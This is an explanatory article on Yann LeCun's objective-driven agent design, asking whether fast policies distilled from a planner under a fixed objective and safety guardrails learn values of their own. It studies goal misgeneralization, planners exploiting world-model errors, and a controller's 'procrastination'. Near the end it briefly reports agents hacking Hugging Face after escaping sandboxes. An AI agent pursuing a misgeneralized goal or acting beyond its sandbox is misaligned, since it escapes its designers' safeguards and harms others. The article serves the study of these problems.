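# Fast policies trained from planners, and whether they carry values of their own

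## A fixed objective, a slow planner and a fast policy

An agent that plans chooses its actions by predicting where each course of action would lead and scoring the predicted outcomes. Some designs for artificial agents keep the scoring function, called the fixed objective, in a separate module. Engineers write it in advance, and later training cannot change it. The planner is the procedure that tries out action sequences and picks the one the objective scores best. Planning takes a lot of computation, so these designs add a policy, a neural network that maps the agent's current situation directly to an action, or to a few candidate actions, in one pass. The policy learns from the planner's past choices and can then act without the planner or the objective. Researchers disagree about what such a network learns from this training, including whether it can come to favor outcomes that the fixed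 objective does not.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun of New York University and Meta. LeCun drew its ideas from control theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science, and does not claim to have been the first to propose them. He expected that getting the whole system to work would probably take many years.

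### The modules

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings, as a list of numbers $s$. The world model is a learned network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can predict many steps ahead by using its own predictions as input. LeCun considers it the most complex piece of the design, and he thinks training it is the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

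The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". Lower is better. One part of the module is the intrinsic cost, LeCun's name for the fixed objective. For a robot it might return a high number for excessive force on a joint, for extreme heat nearby or for a nearly empty battery, and a low number for standing upright or for pleasant contact with people. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a blog post that previewed the design, also lists violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. The other part is the critic, a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The two add up:

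$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is one hard-wired drive, each $TC_j$ is one trainable term of the critic, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights. Training never changes the functions $IC_i$, but LeCun includes a further module, the configurator, which sets up all the others for the task at hand and can adjust the weights to turn individual drives up or down. He warns that a configurator with too much freedom over the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails, hard to control.

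That leaves a short-term memory, which stores states and their costs, and the actor, which produces the actions. The actor has two components, the planner and the policy.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to both learning and outside modification, because the agent's behavior might otherwise collapse or undergo "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This could happen because everything else in the agent adjusts to reduce the cost. If the cost function could adjust too, the easiest way to reduce the cost would be to change the function, perhaps to one that returns zero for every state and so makes all behavior equally good.

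### Acting by planning

LeCun describes two ways the agent can get from perception to action, named after the fast "System 1" and deliberate "System 2" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-2, the agent acts by planning. Suppose a household robot has to carry a plate across a kitchen, and its fixed objective penalizes power use and closeness to extreme heat. One Mode-2 episode then runs as follows.

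1. The perception module turns the camera image into a state $s[0]$, and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a[0], \dots, a[T]$, for instance straight across the room.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores: $F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$.
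5. The actor changes the sequence so that $F$ falls. The modules are differentiable, which means that the system can calculate how a slight change in each action would change the total, and it can shift all the actions in the helpful direction at once. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the sequence is good enough.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. It then starts again from the state in which the robot finds itself.
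7. The memory keeps the states and their costs, as material for training the critic later.

As a made-up example, each step of walking carries a penalty of 1, and a step beside the hot stove carries an extra penalty of 8. The straight route takes two steps, one of them beside the stove, so its total penalty is 10. A detour takes four steps and has a total penalty of 4. The planner chooses the detour, although nobody programmed a rule about walking around stoves.

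Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's change is to have the agent learn the world model, and the critic's share of the cost, from data. Step 4 matters most for the question of values, because in Mode-2 the fixed objective scores the predicted consequences of every action before the robot takes it. If someone moves the stove to a different corner, the scores change accordingly, provided that the perception module still recognizes the stove and the world model still predicts correctly where the robot will end up. Both modules are learned and either can fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the robot still applies the objective afresh to each new situation.

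### Acting without planning

In Mode-1, the agent acts by the policy alone. The perception module produces $s[0]$, the policy computes $a[0] = A(s[0])$, and the action goes to the motors. LeCun writes that this process "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost".

Both of those modules may still be running. The cost module computes the cost of the present state and stores it in memory. The world model can predict the next state, wait for the real one to arrive and use the difference to improve its predictions. All of this is used for record-keeping and later learning and doesn't affect which action the policy picks, so the robot may walk up to the stove while its cost module records a rising cost.

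The policy in this mode, which LeCun calls "reactive", can be more sophisticated than a reflex. It can be a large network, it can look things up in the short-term memory, and the configurator adjusts it for the current task, just as it adjusts the cost. The policy therefore gets some information about what the agent is supposed to be doing, but it never gets a score for the outcome of the action the agent is about to take.

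In LeCun's design, the agent cannot use the logged costs directly to correct the policy afterwards. An action leads to a cost through the outside world, which the agent cannot differentiate as it can its own modules. To find out which way to adjust an action, it would have to try many slightly different actions in the real world and compare the resulting costs. Classical policy-gradient reinforcement learning does roughly this, and LeCun considers it slow and potentially dangerous.

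LeCun proposes distillation instead: the agent plans in Mode-2, and training then adjusts the policy to produce what the planner produced. His slides for a talk earlier that year, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), call this step "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". It is also commonly called amortization, because the computation spent on planning during training is spread over every later use of the policy. In its simplest form, distillation is a case of behavior cloning, the supervised training of a policy on recorded pairs of states and actions, with the planner in place of the human demonstrator. The logged costs can still influence the policy indirectly. They train the critic, a better critic changes later plans, and those plans can become new training targets, but the policy stays the same until someone runs that loop again.

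### Why the design needs both

LeCun argues that an agent should have policies because it can't plan everything with its single world model. He prefers a single model, reconfigured for each task, because it saves hardware and lets the agent apply what it has learned in one task to another. But the model can serve only one task at a time, and planning requires running it repeatedly over many steps. A policy needs only a single pass through a network. The agent can hold several policies, each specialized for some set of tasks, and run them in parallel while the world model is being used for something else, much as a person can drive while holding a conversation.

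The other reason is speed, which recent measurements show still matters. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy of world models in which each level predicts farther ahead than the one below. The top level plans coarsely toward the goal, and its predicted states become subgoals for the level beneath. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning than a single level did. The system has no policy and finds every action by repeated optimization.

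In November 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *WARP-JEPA* that iterative planning took about 97% of an episode's running time on long tasks. The slowest case, a four-level model in the maze, averaged 92.5 seconds per episode on an Nvidia H200, a data-center processor. Planning takes this long because it runs in nested loops. At each level the planner starts from 25 to 800 candidate sequences and revises them in up to 90 rounds, and the whole hierarchy replans after every ten steps in the environment. On a short task, placing a cube, planning took 80% of an episode lasting about 3.5 seconds. Each setting was timed on only ten tasks with one trained model, so the exact times are not very reliable, but planning's share hardly changed across nine long-task settings. Li and colleagues had also made the planner more efficient before timing it, without changing the actions it chose.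 Replacing the optimizer with learned networks cut the slowest case to about 7 seconds per episode.

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives a planning time of about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta world model that plans for robot arms. A physical robot would pause for that long between movements.

These systems implement only part of LeCun's design. The system built by Zhang and colleagues has no module of built-in drives; its planner minimizes the distance between the predicted final state and a goal state that the user supplies. The measurements are therefore evidence about how slow planning is, but not about how a hard-wired objective would behave. A full set of drives would be part of the same loop, though, and there is no reason to expect it to make the loop faster.

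### The critic and the policy

In this design, the critic and the policy are both learned and both have something to do with values, but the question of learned values concerns the policy. A reader from reinforcement learning could take it to be about the critic, because "value" in that field usually refers to a critic's output, which is an estimate of future reward or cost.

The critic predicts the objective. During planning, the memory stores each state along with the time and the intrinsic cost. Later the critic takes an old state $s_\tau$ and tries to predict the intrinsic cost at some later moment, and training reduces the squared error

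$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2.$$

In the kitchen, the critic might learn that a pan left on a lit burner means trouble a minute later, so the planner doesn't have to simulate the whole minute. LeCun also has the configurator use the critic to set subgoals within a larger task. The critic can be wrong, and its errors directly affect the planner's scores, because the planner minimizes the sum of the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate. But the critic forecasts something that the fixed objective will later measure, so its errors can be calculated from the stored readings.

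The policy replaces the planner and outputs an action without scoring any plans, whereas a critic with bad estimates only distorts the scoring. In plain distillation, the policy is trained to match the action that the planner chose in the same state. The planner used the intrinsic cost to choose that action, but the cost isn't part of the training comparison. A policy that reproduces the planner's actions therefore counts as fully trained, whatever basis it uses to choose them.

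### The unfamiliar kitchen

LeCun argues for specifying an agent's behavior through an objective rather than programming it directly, because unexpected conditions can invalidate a programmed behavior, while an agent with an objective can find another way to satisfy it. The argument is good, but it is awkward for his own policy module, which stores a mapping from situations to actions. Unlike a list of programmed rules, a trained network does extend its mapping to situations it has never met, but the difficulty lies in how it does so.

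Suppose the stove stood under a window in every kitchen where the robot planned its routes. The policy trained on those plans avoids the stove as reliably as the planner did. The robot then works in a house where the stove is next to the door and only a cool shelf is under the window. This kind of difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

The policy may have acquired only habits. A habit is a learned link from a situation to an action that does not depend on the action's outcome, such as turning left at the corner of the counter. In the new kitchen the robot still turns left there, whether or not this takes it past the stove. Or the policy may have acquired a learned value, which is a disposition in the weights to bring about or avoid an outcome by whatever means are available, whether or not the fixed objective favors it. If the robot has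 learned to avoid getting burned, it will also find its way around the stove by the door, and the learned value agrees with the objective. But it could instead have learned to avoid coming near a window, which would have produced exactly the same behavior in every training kitchen. In the new one, the robot would then take skillful detours around a harmless shelf and ignore the stove. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit, under distribution shift, of a goal that fitted training but was not the intended one.

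We cannot distinguish these cases using records from the old kitchens, because the robot made the same moves in all of them. In the new kitchen, the cost module will register the heat only once the robot is standing in it. If the policy acts without using the objective, what determines its choice in a situation the planner never solved?

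## How the planner's choices are trained into the policy's weights

When a policy acts alone in a situation the planner never solved, it can rely only on what training has left in its weights. Training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the policy's output was on an example. To compute the loss, engineers can compare the policy's action with the planner's, use the objective to score what the policy's action would lead to, or combine such a score with the recorded actions of demonstrators. The choice of loss affects how much the policy can learn about the objective.

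### Copying the planner's actions

In LeCun's form of distillation, the planner's lowest-cost sequence $\check a[0], \dots, \check a[T]$ serves as the target, and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\sum_{t} D\big(\check a[t],\, A_\theta(s[t])\big),$$

where $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two actions are. LeCun leaves the choice of $D$ open. If the actions are lists of motor commands, $D$ could be the squared distance, and training then corrects the policy's output in proportion to the gap between the two actions.

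Since the objective has no part in this comparison, training ignores how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the household robot is again passing close to a stove on its left. Veering five degrees left or five degrees right takes it equally far from the planned course, although only the left veer brings it up against the stove. A policy that cannot match the planner everywhere will therefore make errors without regard to how serious they are. It also inherits the planner's mistakes. If the optimizer stopped at a mediocre plan, or the world model predicted wrongly, the training target is a bad action and the policy learns to produce it.

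LeCun would also use the policy, which is trained on the planner's output, to draft plans. The policy proposes an action for the current state, the world model predicts the next state, and these two steps repeat until the draft is complete. The planner then improves the draft instead of starting from scratch.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had built such a loop five years earlier for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The planner, or expert, was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations one line at a time and spends more simulations on moves that have turned out well so far. The policy, or apprentice, was a neural network. One round of training works as follows.

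1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for good moves in each of these positions.
3. Training fits the apprentice to the results of the search.
4. The apprentice's move probabilities enter the search formula as a bonus, so the next search starts from better guesses.

Because the positions come from the apprentice's own play, the expert also supplies moves for situations the apprentice reached by mistake. A policy trained only on the expert's games would rarely see those situations. The proven error bounds for imitation depend on whose play supplies the training positions.

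Anthony and his co-authors tried two kinds of target for the apprentice. One was simply the move the expert chose. The other was the share of simulations that the search spent on each move, with the loss

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that tried move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s)$ is their total, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the apprentice gives to that move. The shares produced a stronger player, even though it predicted the expert's chosen move slightly less often. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its simulations between them, and the apprentice loses little by preferring either one. The shares thus restore some of the information about cost that a single chosen action leaves out.

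AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that David Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), runs a similar loop for chess, shogi and Go. A single network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move and a forecast $v$ of the game's result. During self-play the search runs 800 simulations before each move, guided by both outputs. When the game ends with result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, training reduces

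$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term corrects the forecast. The middle term fits the move probabilities to $\pi_a$, the share of simulations that went to each move. If 600 of the 800 simulations went to one move, 180 to another and 20 to a third, the targets are 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. The last term keeps the weights small.

In LeCun's terms, the rules of the game supply both the fixed objective, which is the result $z$, and a perfect world model. The forecast $v$ is a critic, and the move probabilities are the policy. The policy's target again leaves out why the search preferred a move. But the policy and the critic share most of the network's layers, so each correction to the forecast also changes weights that the policy uses. An AlphaZero policy can therefore draw on information about winning and losing that a policy trained only on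 $D$ may lack. The loss doesn't show whether the policy's moves depend on that information, so finding out requires examining the trained network.

The targets in this loop are also not independent of the policy, since its earlier probabilities influenced which moves the search examined.

### Training on the cost itself

It is possible to skip the planner and train directly on the objective. The policy proposes the actions, and the world model and the objective evaluate them as they do in planning. Since every part is differentiable, the chain rule links the cost $C$ to the policy's weights:

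$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat s}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat s}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factors are how much the cost changes with the predicted state $\hat s$, how much that state changes with the action, and how much the action changes with the policy's weights. Engineers compute slopes through the world model but keep its own weights frozen. A Mode-2 planner can use the same slopes to improve one plan and then discard them, whereas policy training uses them to change the network that will produce all later plans.

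Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a controller this way for four simulated tasks. They took a published world model that turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how the list will change. The controller receives the last three images and an image of the goal. It drafts a plan of five blocks, each with five actions, and the world model predicts the state $\hat z_j$ after each block $j$. The cost is the squared distance to the goal state $z_G$, averaged over the 192 numbers:

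$$d_j = \tfrac{1}{192}\,\lVert \hat z_j - z_G \rVert^2.$$

The controller revises the plan three times, each time using the predicted states and their distances from the goal. The agent then carries out the first block, and the procedure starts again with a new image.

For each training example, Bansal and colleagues pick a moment in a recorded episode and use a later image from the same episode as the goal. The recorded agent needed $q$ blocks to get from one to the other, with $q$ between 1 and 5. The loss, which they call arrival-and-hold, is

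$$d_q + \frac{\lambda}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j,$$

with a plan length $H$ of 5 and $\lambda = 0.5$. The arrival term $d_q$ penalizes distance from the goal at the time when the recorded agent got there. The hold term penalizes distance in the blocks after that, and it is zero when $q = H$. The controller never receives $q$ as an input, so it must work out from the images how soon it can arrive.

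Bansal and colleagues adopted this loss after an earlier version failed. That version put its main weight on $d_5$, the distance at the end of the plan. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped object into a target position, the controller succeeded in 88% of episodes when it carried out each plan to the end, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. Control engineers would expect the reverse, because frequent replanning lets an agent correct its errors. The team suspected a bug and ruled out six explanations, including chance and too short a time limit, before tracing the problem to the loss.

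In their example, the goal is only one block away. A slow plan has distances to the goal of 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014 after its five blocks, while a direct plan has 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.014. Scoring only the final distance gives both plans 0.014. The controller learned to reach its smallest distance at block five however near the goal was. If it replans after every block, the end of the plan moves one block later each time, so the controller keeps approaching the goal while delaying its arrival. Bansal and colleagues call this "horizon-reset procrastination".

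They also fitted the equation $x_{n+1} = c\,x_n + b$ to the distance $x_n$ at successive replans. With the old loss, $c$ was 0.579 and $b$ was 0.041, so the distance settles at $b/(1-c)$, or about 0.10, however long the agent continues. As the equation predicts, quadrupling the time limit left success at about 50%. The arrival-and-hold loss is 0.106 for the dawdling plan and 0.022 for the prompt one. With this loss, the settling distance fell to about 0.04, and success with replanning after every block rose to 94%. Further tests showed that moving the arrival term from block 5 to block $q$ accounts for the whole improvement.

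The goal was the same in both versions. The old loss barely distinguished between arriving early and arriving late, and training happened to produce a controller that arrives late. This did little harm when the agent finished its plans, but it caused many failures once the agent replanned after every block. The result shows that a policy can acquire a disposition that its loss barely favors over the alternatives. This disposition shouldn't be called a learned value, because nothing in the tests suggests that the controller would seek delay by other means.

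*LePlanner* reports 98% success on PushT in its abstract but 94% in its results section. According to an appendix, the 98% figure comes from one set of 50 tasks that the team selected from eleven sets. Success across all eleven ranged from 88% to 100% and averaged 94.5%, so 94% is the fairer number.

The main gain is in computation. A first draft and three revisions, each five blocks long, require 4 × 5 = 20 predicted transitions per plan. Bansal and colleagues compare this with the cross-entropy method, a planner that samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, drawing each new round from around the best sequences of the last. That takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 transitions. The time per episode fell less, by a factor of 3 to 49, depending on the task and how often the agent replanned. On PushT, the cross-entropy method reached 90% when it carried out whole plans, so the two methods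 have similar success rates when each runs at its better setting.

Training on the cost, unlike copying, gives the weights information about which changes to an action would improve the predicted outcome, and by how much. The controller can therefore find actions that no demonstrator took. On 256 held-out examples, its first block of actions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.55 with the recorded block, where 1 would mean the same direction. Its plans still ended much closer to the goal than a replay of the recorded actions did, at a distance of 0.021 versus 0.393. However, these distances appear to be predictions from the same world model that was used to train the controller.

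Training also carries the world model's errors into the policy's weights. In one episode of a navigation task, the world model predicted that the agent would get stuck at a wall, but the real agent went through the doorway. The policy can also learn odd actions because the world model wrongly predicts excellent results for them. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues added a small penalty for actions more unusual than 95% of the recorded ones. When they removed it from the earlier version of the controller, success hardly changed, but the share of such unusual actions rose from 19% to 65%. The demonstrators therefore influence even this controller by setting the range in which it acts, though the penalty doesn't favor any particular action within that range.

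The controller learns to revise plans during training, and its revisions can fail outside the training conditions. Bansal and colleagues trained it with three revisions and then let it make more. The predicted distance improved through the fifth revision and got worse from the sixth onward, while the plan kept changing. A planner that scores each candidate can keep the best plan it has found. LePlanner receives the scores as input, but its weights determine how it uses them.

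Unlike the hard-wired drives in LeCun's design, LePlanner's cost depends on a trained encoder. It is the distance between lists of numbers that the encoder produces, so the encoder's training determines what counts as close to the goal. Freezing the encoder stops this measure from drifting but doesn't guarantee that it was right to begin with. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained encoders so that the distance between two states reflects how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. They tested them in a room divided by a wall with a door, where a spot just behind the wall may look close in an image but be a long walk away. When the agent's training data contained small steps, planning with the best of these encoders succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 55% for an encoder trained mainly for prediction.

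### Adding the demonstrators' actions

In WARP-JEPA, Li and colleagues put demonstrated actions directly into the loss. They kept a hierarchy of world models frozen and trained a network for each level, called a proposer, which outputs several candidate plans in one pass. There are $K = 32$ candidates at the top level and 16 at the levels below. The world model predicts where each candidate would lead, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The proposer's loss is

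$$(1-\varepsilon)\,C^{(k^*)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C^{(k)} + \lambda \min_k \big\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{\text{demo}} \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $C^{(k)}$ is the predicted cost of candidate $k$, essentially its final distance from the goal, and $k^*$ is the candidate with the lowest cost. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, training mainly reduces the cost of that candidate, but gives the others a little weight so they don't become useless. This lets different candidates specialize in different routes, such as left and right around an obstacle. A network with a single output might average the two and steer into the obstacle. The last term measures how far the demonstrator's actions are from the nearest candidate, so only one candidate has to resemble them.

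Replacing iterative optimization with the proposers made episodes run 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the long tasks and about 3 times faster on the short cube task. Li and colleagues also used Push-T, the same block-pushing task, to examine what the proposer had learned. They varied the source of the top-level plan and measured the plan's predicted cost, the squared difference between its first action and the demonstrated one, and success on 150 tasks.

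| Source of the top-level plan | Predicted cost | Difference from demonstrators | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Online planning | 16.9 | 4.23 | 42.0% |
| Learned proposer | 73.7 | 1.25 | 48.0% |
| Proposer trained without the demonstration term | 74.7 | 3.14 | 42.7% |
| Average of the proposer's 32 candidates | 314.8 | 0.97 | 28.0% |
| Demonstrators' own actions | 215.0 | 0.00 | not tested |

Online planning found plans with a much lower predicted cost than the proposer's, but they didn't work better in practice. Li and colleagues suspect that the optimizer exploits errors in the world model. The last row supports this, because the demonstrators' actions, taken from recorded expert episodes, had about 13 times the predicted cost of the planner's actions. Improving the proposer's plans with five steps of online optimization also lowered the predicted cost, from 73.7 to 23.2, but success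 over 350 tasks was 50.6%, against 51.1% without the extra steps.

The difference between 42% and 48% is not statistically significant on 150 tasks. In a larger comparison, on 750 tasks with three separately trained world models, the same type of proposer clearly did better, with 55.9% against 40.8%. This is good evidence for the proposer as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed, because the proposer also differs from the online planner in other ways.

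When the proposer was trained without the demonstration term, its predicted cost was almost the same, but its actions were much further from the demonstrators'. For comparison, a plan of all zeros differs from the demonstrators' actions by 3.96. The proposer's success rate was also about five points lower, which could be chance. It seems that many plans had roughly the same predicted cost, and that the demonstration term moved the proposer toward those that resembled the demonstrators' actions. The weights trained with that term therefore hold the demonstrators' tendencies as well as information about the objective. If the demonstrators had always pushed the block from the left for no particular reason, a cost that was the same for left and right would not have trained the habit away.

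WARP-JEPA and LePlanner both use the world model before every decision, so neither is a pure Mode-1 policy. In WARP-JEPA, the demonstrators' tendencies affect which candidate plans are available, but the cost still determines which one the agent follows.

### What the training data leave open

All three kinds of training share a limit, which a made-up example can show. A robot crosses rooms in which a vase stands on the direct route. The objective has a penalty of 1 for each step and 50 for breaking the vase. The direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 12, so the planner compares total penalties of 60 and 12 and takes the detour. In training, the vase always stands on a dark tile, and there are no other dark tiles. "Avoid vases" and "avoid dark tiles" therefore fit the planner's actions equally well, and the divergence $D$ is zero for a policy that follows either rule.

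In use, 20% of the vases stand on light tiles. The planner still takes the detour and pays 12 in every room. The policy that avoids dark tiles takes the detour in 80% of the rooms and walks through the vase in the others, where it pays 10 + 50 = 60. Its average cost is

$$0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 60 = 21.6.$$

It breaks a vase in every fifth room, although it matched the planner perfectly in training.

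Training on the cost doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because both rules have a predicted cost of 12 in every training room. Demonstrations don't resolve it either, since a demonstrator who walks around the vases also walks around the dark tiles.

When two features always occur together in training, a policy's starting weights can determine how it responds to one without the other. In a very simple policy, let $v$ be 1 if there is a vase ahead and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be 1 if there is a dark tile ahead and 0 otherwise. The policy steps aside when $w_v v + w_d d$ is greater than 1. Because $v$ and $d$ are always equal in training, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Suppose training brings their sum to 1.6. If both weights began at 0, each ends at 0.8, and a vase on a light tile is not enough to make the robot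 step aside. If they began at 0.5 and −0.1, they end at 1.1 and 0.5, and the robot avoids the vase. The planner's actions were identical in both cases. Large networks construct their own features and are harder to analyze, but something other than the data must also determine which feature they rely on, perhaps how easy each one is to detect.

The data also don't determine how heavily the objective penalizes a broken vase. The detour adds two steps, so a planner would take it at any penalty above 2. A policy that has correctly learned to avoid vases could have learned to act as if the penalty were 3. In a room where the detour adds 30 steps, this policy would walk through the vase, while the planner would still go around, at a total cost of 40 instead of 60. Training on the cost does make each broken vase count for 50 while the policy is still breaking them. But once the policy takes the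 detour in every training room, the predicted cost is 12 whether the penalty is 3 or 50.

The policy may not have learned anything about vases or tiles. If every vase stood five steps from the door, the habit "step aside after five steps" would fit the data just as well. This habit would cost only 12 per room even with vases on light tiles, as long as they were still five steps from the door. Good results in new rooms therefore don't prove that the policy has learned the right value.

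Let $a^*_C(s)$ be the best action in state $s$ under objective $C$. The training data are the pairs $(s, a^*_C(s))$ for the states in some training set $S$. Any other objective $C'$ with the same best actions on $S$ produces the same data, so the data do not determine the objective, even if the planner is perfect and the number of examples from $S$ is unlimited. LeCun mentions another kind of imitation learning, in which the agent infers an objective from a teacher's behavior and then plans with it. The same ambiguity arises there, because more than one objective can explain the behavior.

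Candidate objectives can be distinguished only in states where they call for different actions. In the example, rooms with a vase on a light tile would be enough to rule out the tile-avoiding policy, because the planner would take the detour there and the policy would not. The planner can supply the right action for any such room if someone includes the room in training before the policy has to cross it alone.

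## The view that the fixed objective stays in charge

On the simplest view, the policy has no values because it only stores answers. The planner worked out each answer under the fixed objective, and training put the answers into weights so that the agent can retrieve them quickly. A printed table of logarithms works in much the same way. Mathematicians compute its entries by a rule, and readers can look them up without applying the rule themselves. Readers would treat a wrong entry as a misprint, not as evidence that the table follows a different rule.

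On this view, the robot that walks through vases on light tiles has some wrong entries for rooms the planner never solved. These errors should be temporary, because more data from the planner reduces them. The planner also remains part of the agent, so it can take over in an unfamiliar room and apply the objective directly. Its choices there can become new training targets. Every round of training pushes the policy toward what the objective favors, even though the objective doesn't pick each fast action.

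### LeCun's guardrail argument

If this view is right, engineers can make the whole agent safe by writing safety into the objective. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, divides the objective into two kinds of terms. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail objectives are immutable terms meant to ensure safety, and they apply to every predicted state along the way. With guardrails $G_k$, the planner minimizes roughly

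$$F = C_{\text{task}}(s[T]) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k G_k(s[t]).$$

For a robot carrying a knife, one $G_k$ might be high whenever the blade comes close to a person. The robot would then reject a plan that swings the knife past someone's face, even if the knife ends up in the right place. In a hierarchical planner, each level has its own guardrails, so they apply to the coarse route as well as the arm movements. Where the world model is uncertain, the planner can plan for the worst of several possible outcomes.

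LeCun contrasts this with large language models, which produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their developers shape the answers by fine-tuning, or further training on examples and human ratings. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview conducted by James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that however many questions the developers cover, many rarer ones remain for which nobody trained the model, and on those it can suddenly produce nonsense. A planner can handle new situations because it searches for a solution to the problem at hand.

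LeCun would build chatbots on the same principle. A planner would first optimize an abstract representation of the answer, with guardrails for factuality, toxicity and style, and a language model would only turn the result into words. He expects such a system not to need fine-tuning on human ratings and claims that minimizing its objectives provides guarantees.

His other objection is a calculation. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

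$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, that is about 90.5% for $n = 100$ and about 37% for $n = 1000$. LeCun concludes that language models need a major redesign. The formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that the model never recovers from a mistake, so it overstates the problem for a model that can notice and correct its errors.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has kept to this position. In a Paris talk from his time at Meta, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which depend on fine-tuning. According to Digital Watch's conference report *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make future systems safe by construction and compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

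He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs describes agents that use world models "to plan action sequences to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun again presented planning as the purpose of a model that predicts the results of actions. In June he told the VivaTech conference that AMI's approach could lead to systems that anticipate the outcomes of their own actions, Observer reported.

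These remarks are all about planning. The statement by AMI Labs doesn't mention a policy that acts without planning. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun explains how chess and Go programs use a network to choose which moves the search explores, but he doesn't discuss a network that acts alone. LeCun includes both the fast mode and the guardrails in his 2023 slides, but doesn't show how the guardrails' protection would carry over to the trained policy.

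AMI Labs may have dropped the fast mode, or may regard it as an engineering detail. But the company plans to work on robotics and industrial process control, where a controller often can't wait several seconds for each decision. Unless planning becomes much faster, AMI Labs will probably need something like a policy.

In his latest comments on safety, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on poorly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test such agents. The incidents include the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". On this account, the engineers were at fault, not any goal that the agents had learned for themselves. OpenAI builds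 its agents on language models rather than on LeCun's design, so the incidents don't test his guardrails.

### The premise that Mode-1 needs

The guardrail argument holds as stated for Mode-2, because the guardrails affect every decision. But the protection is only as good as the predictions and the guardrail functions, and LeCun listed planning with an inaccurate world model as an unsolved problem.

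The guardrails also need enough weight. In the earlier kitchen example, the straight route past the stove had a cost of 10. If the only detour took eleven steps, each with a cost of 1, the planner would choose the route past the stove. When a guardrail is one term in a sum, a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it. The phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests a strict limit instead, but AMI Labs does not give the mathematics.

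In Mode-1, the guardrails affect the agent's actions only through the plans from which the policy learned. To extend the argument to Mode-1, LeCun must also assume that, in the situations where the policy is used, its actions score nearly as well on the fixed objective as the planner's would have. If so, the guardrails protect the agent in both modes.

If this view is false, LeCun's complaints about language models apply to his own policy. In the 2023 slides, he faults them because "they mimic behaviors from the training set" and because they perform a fixed number of computing steps between input and output. A policy trained to copy the planner does both. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* reports that he regards language models as "System 1" thinking, a kind of sophisticated reflex. He also named Mode-1 by analogy with System 1.

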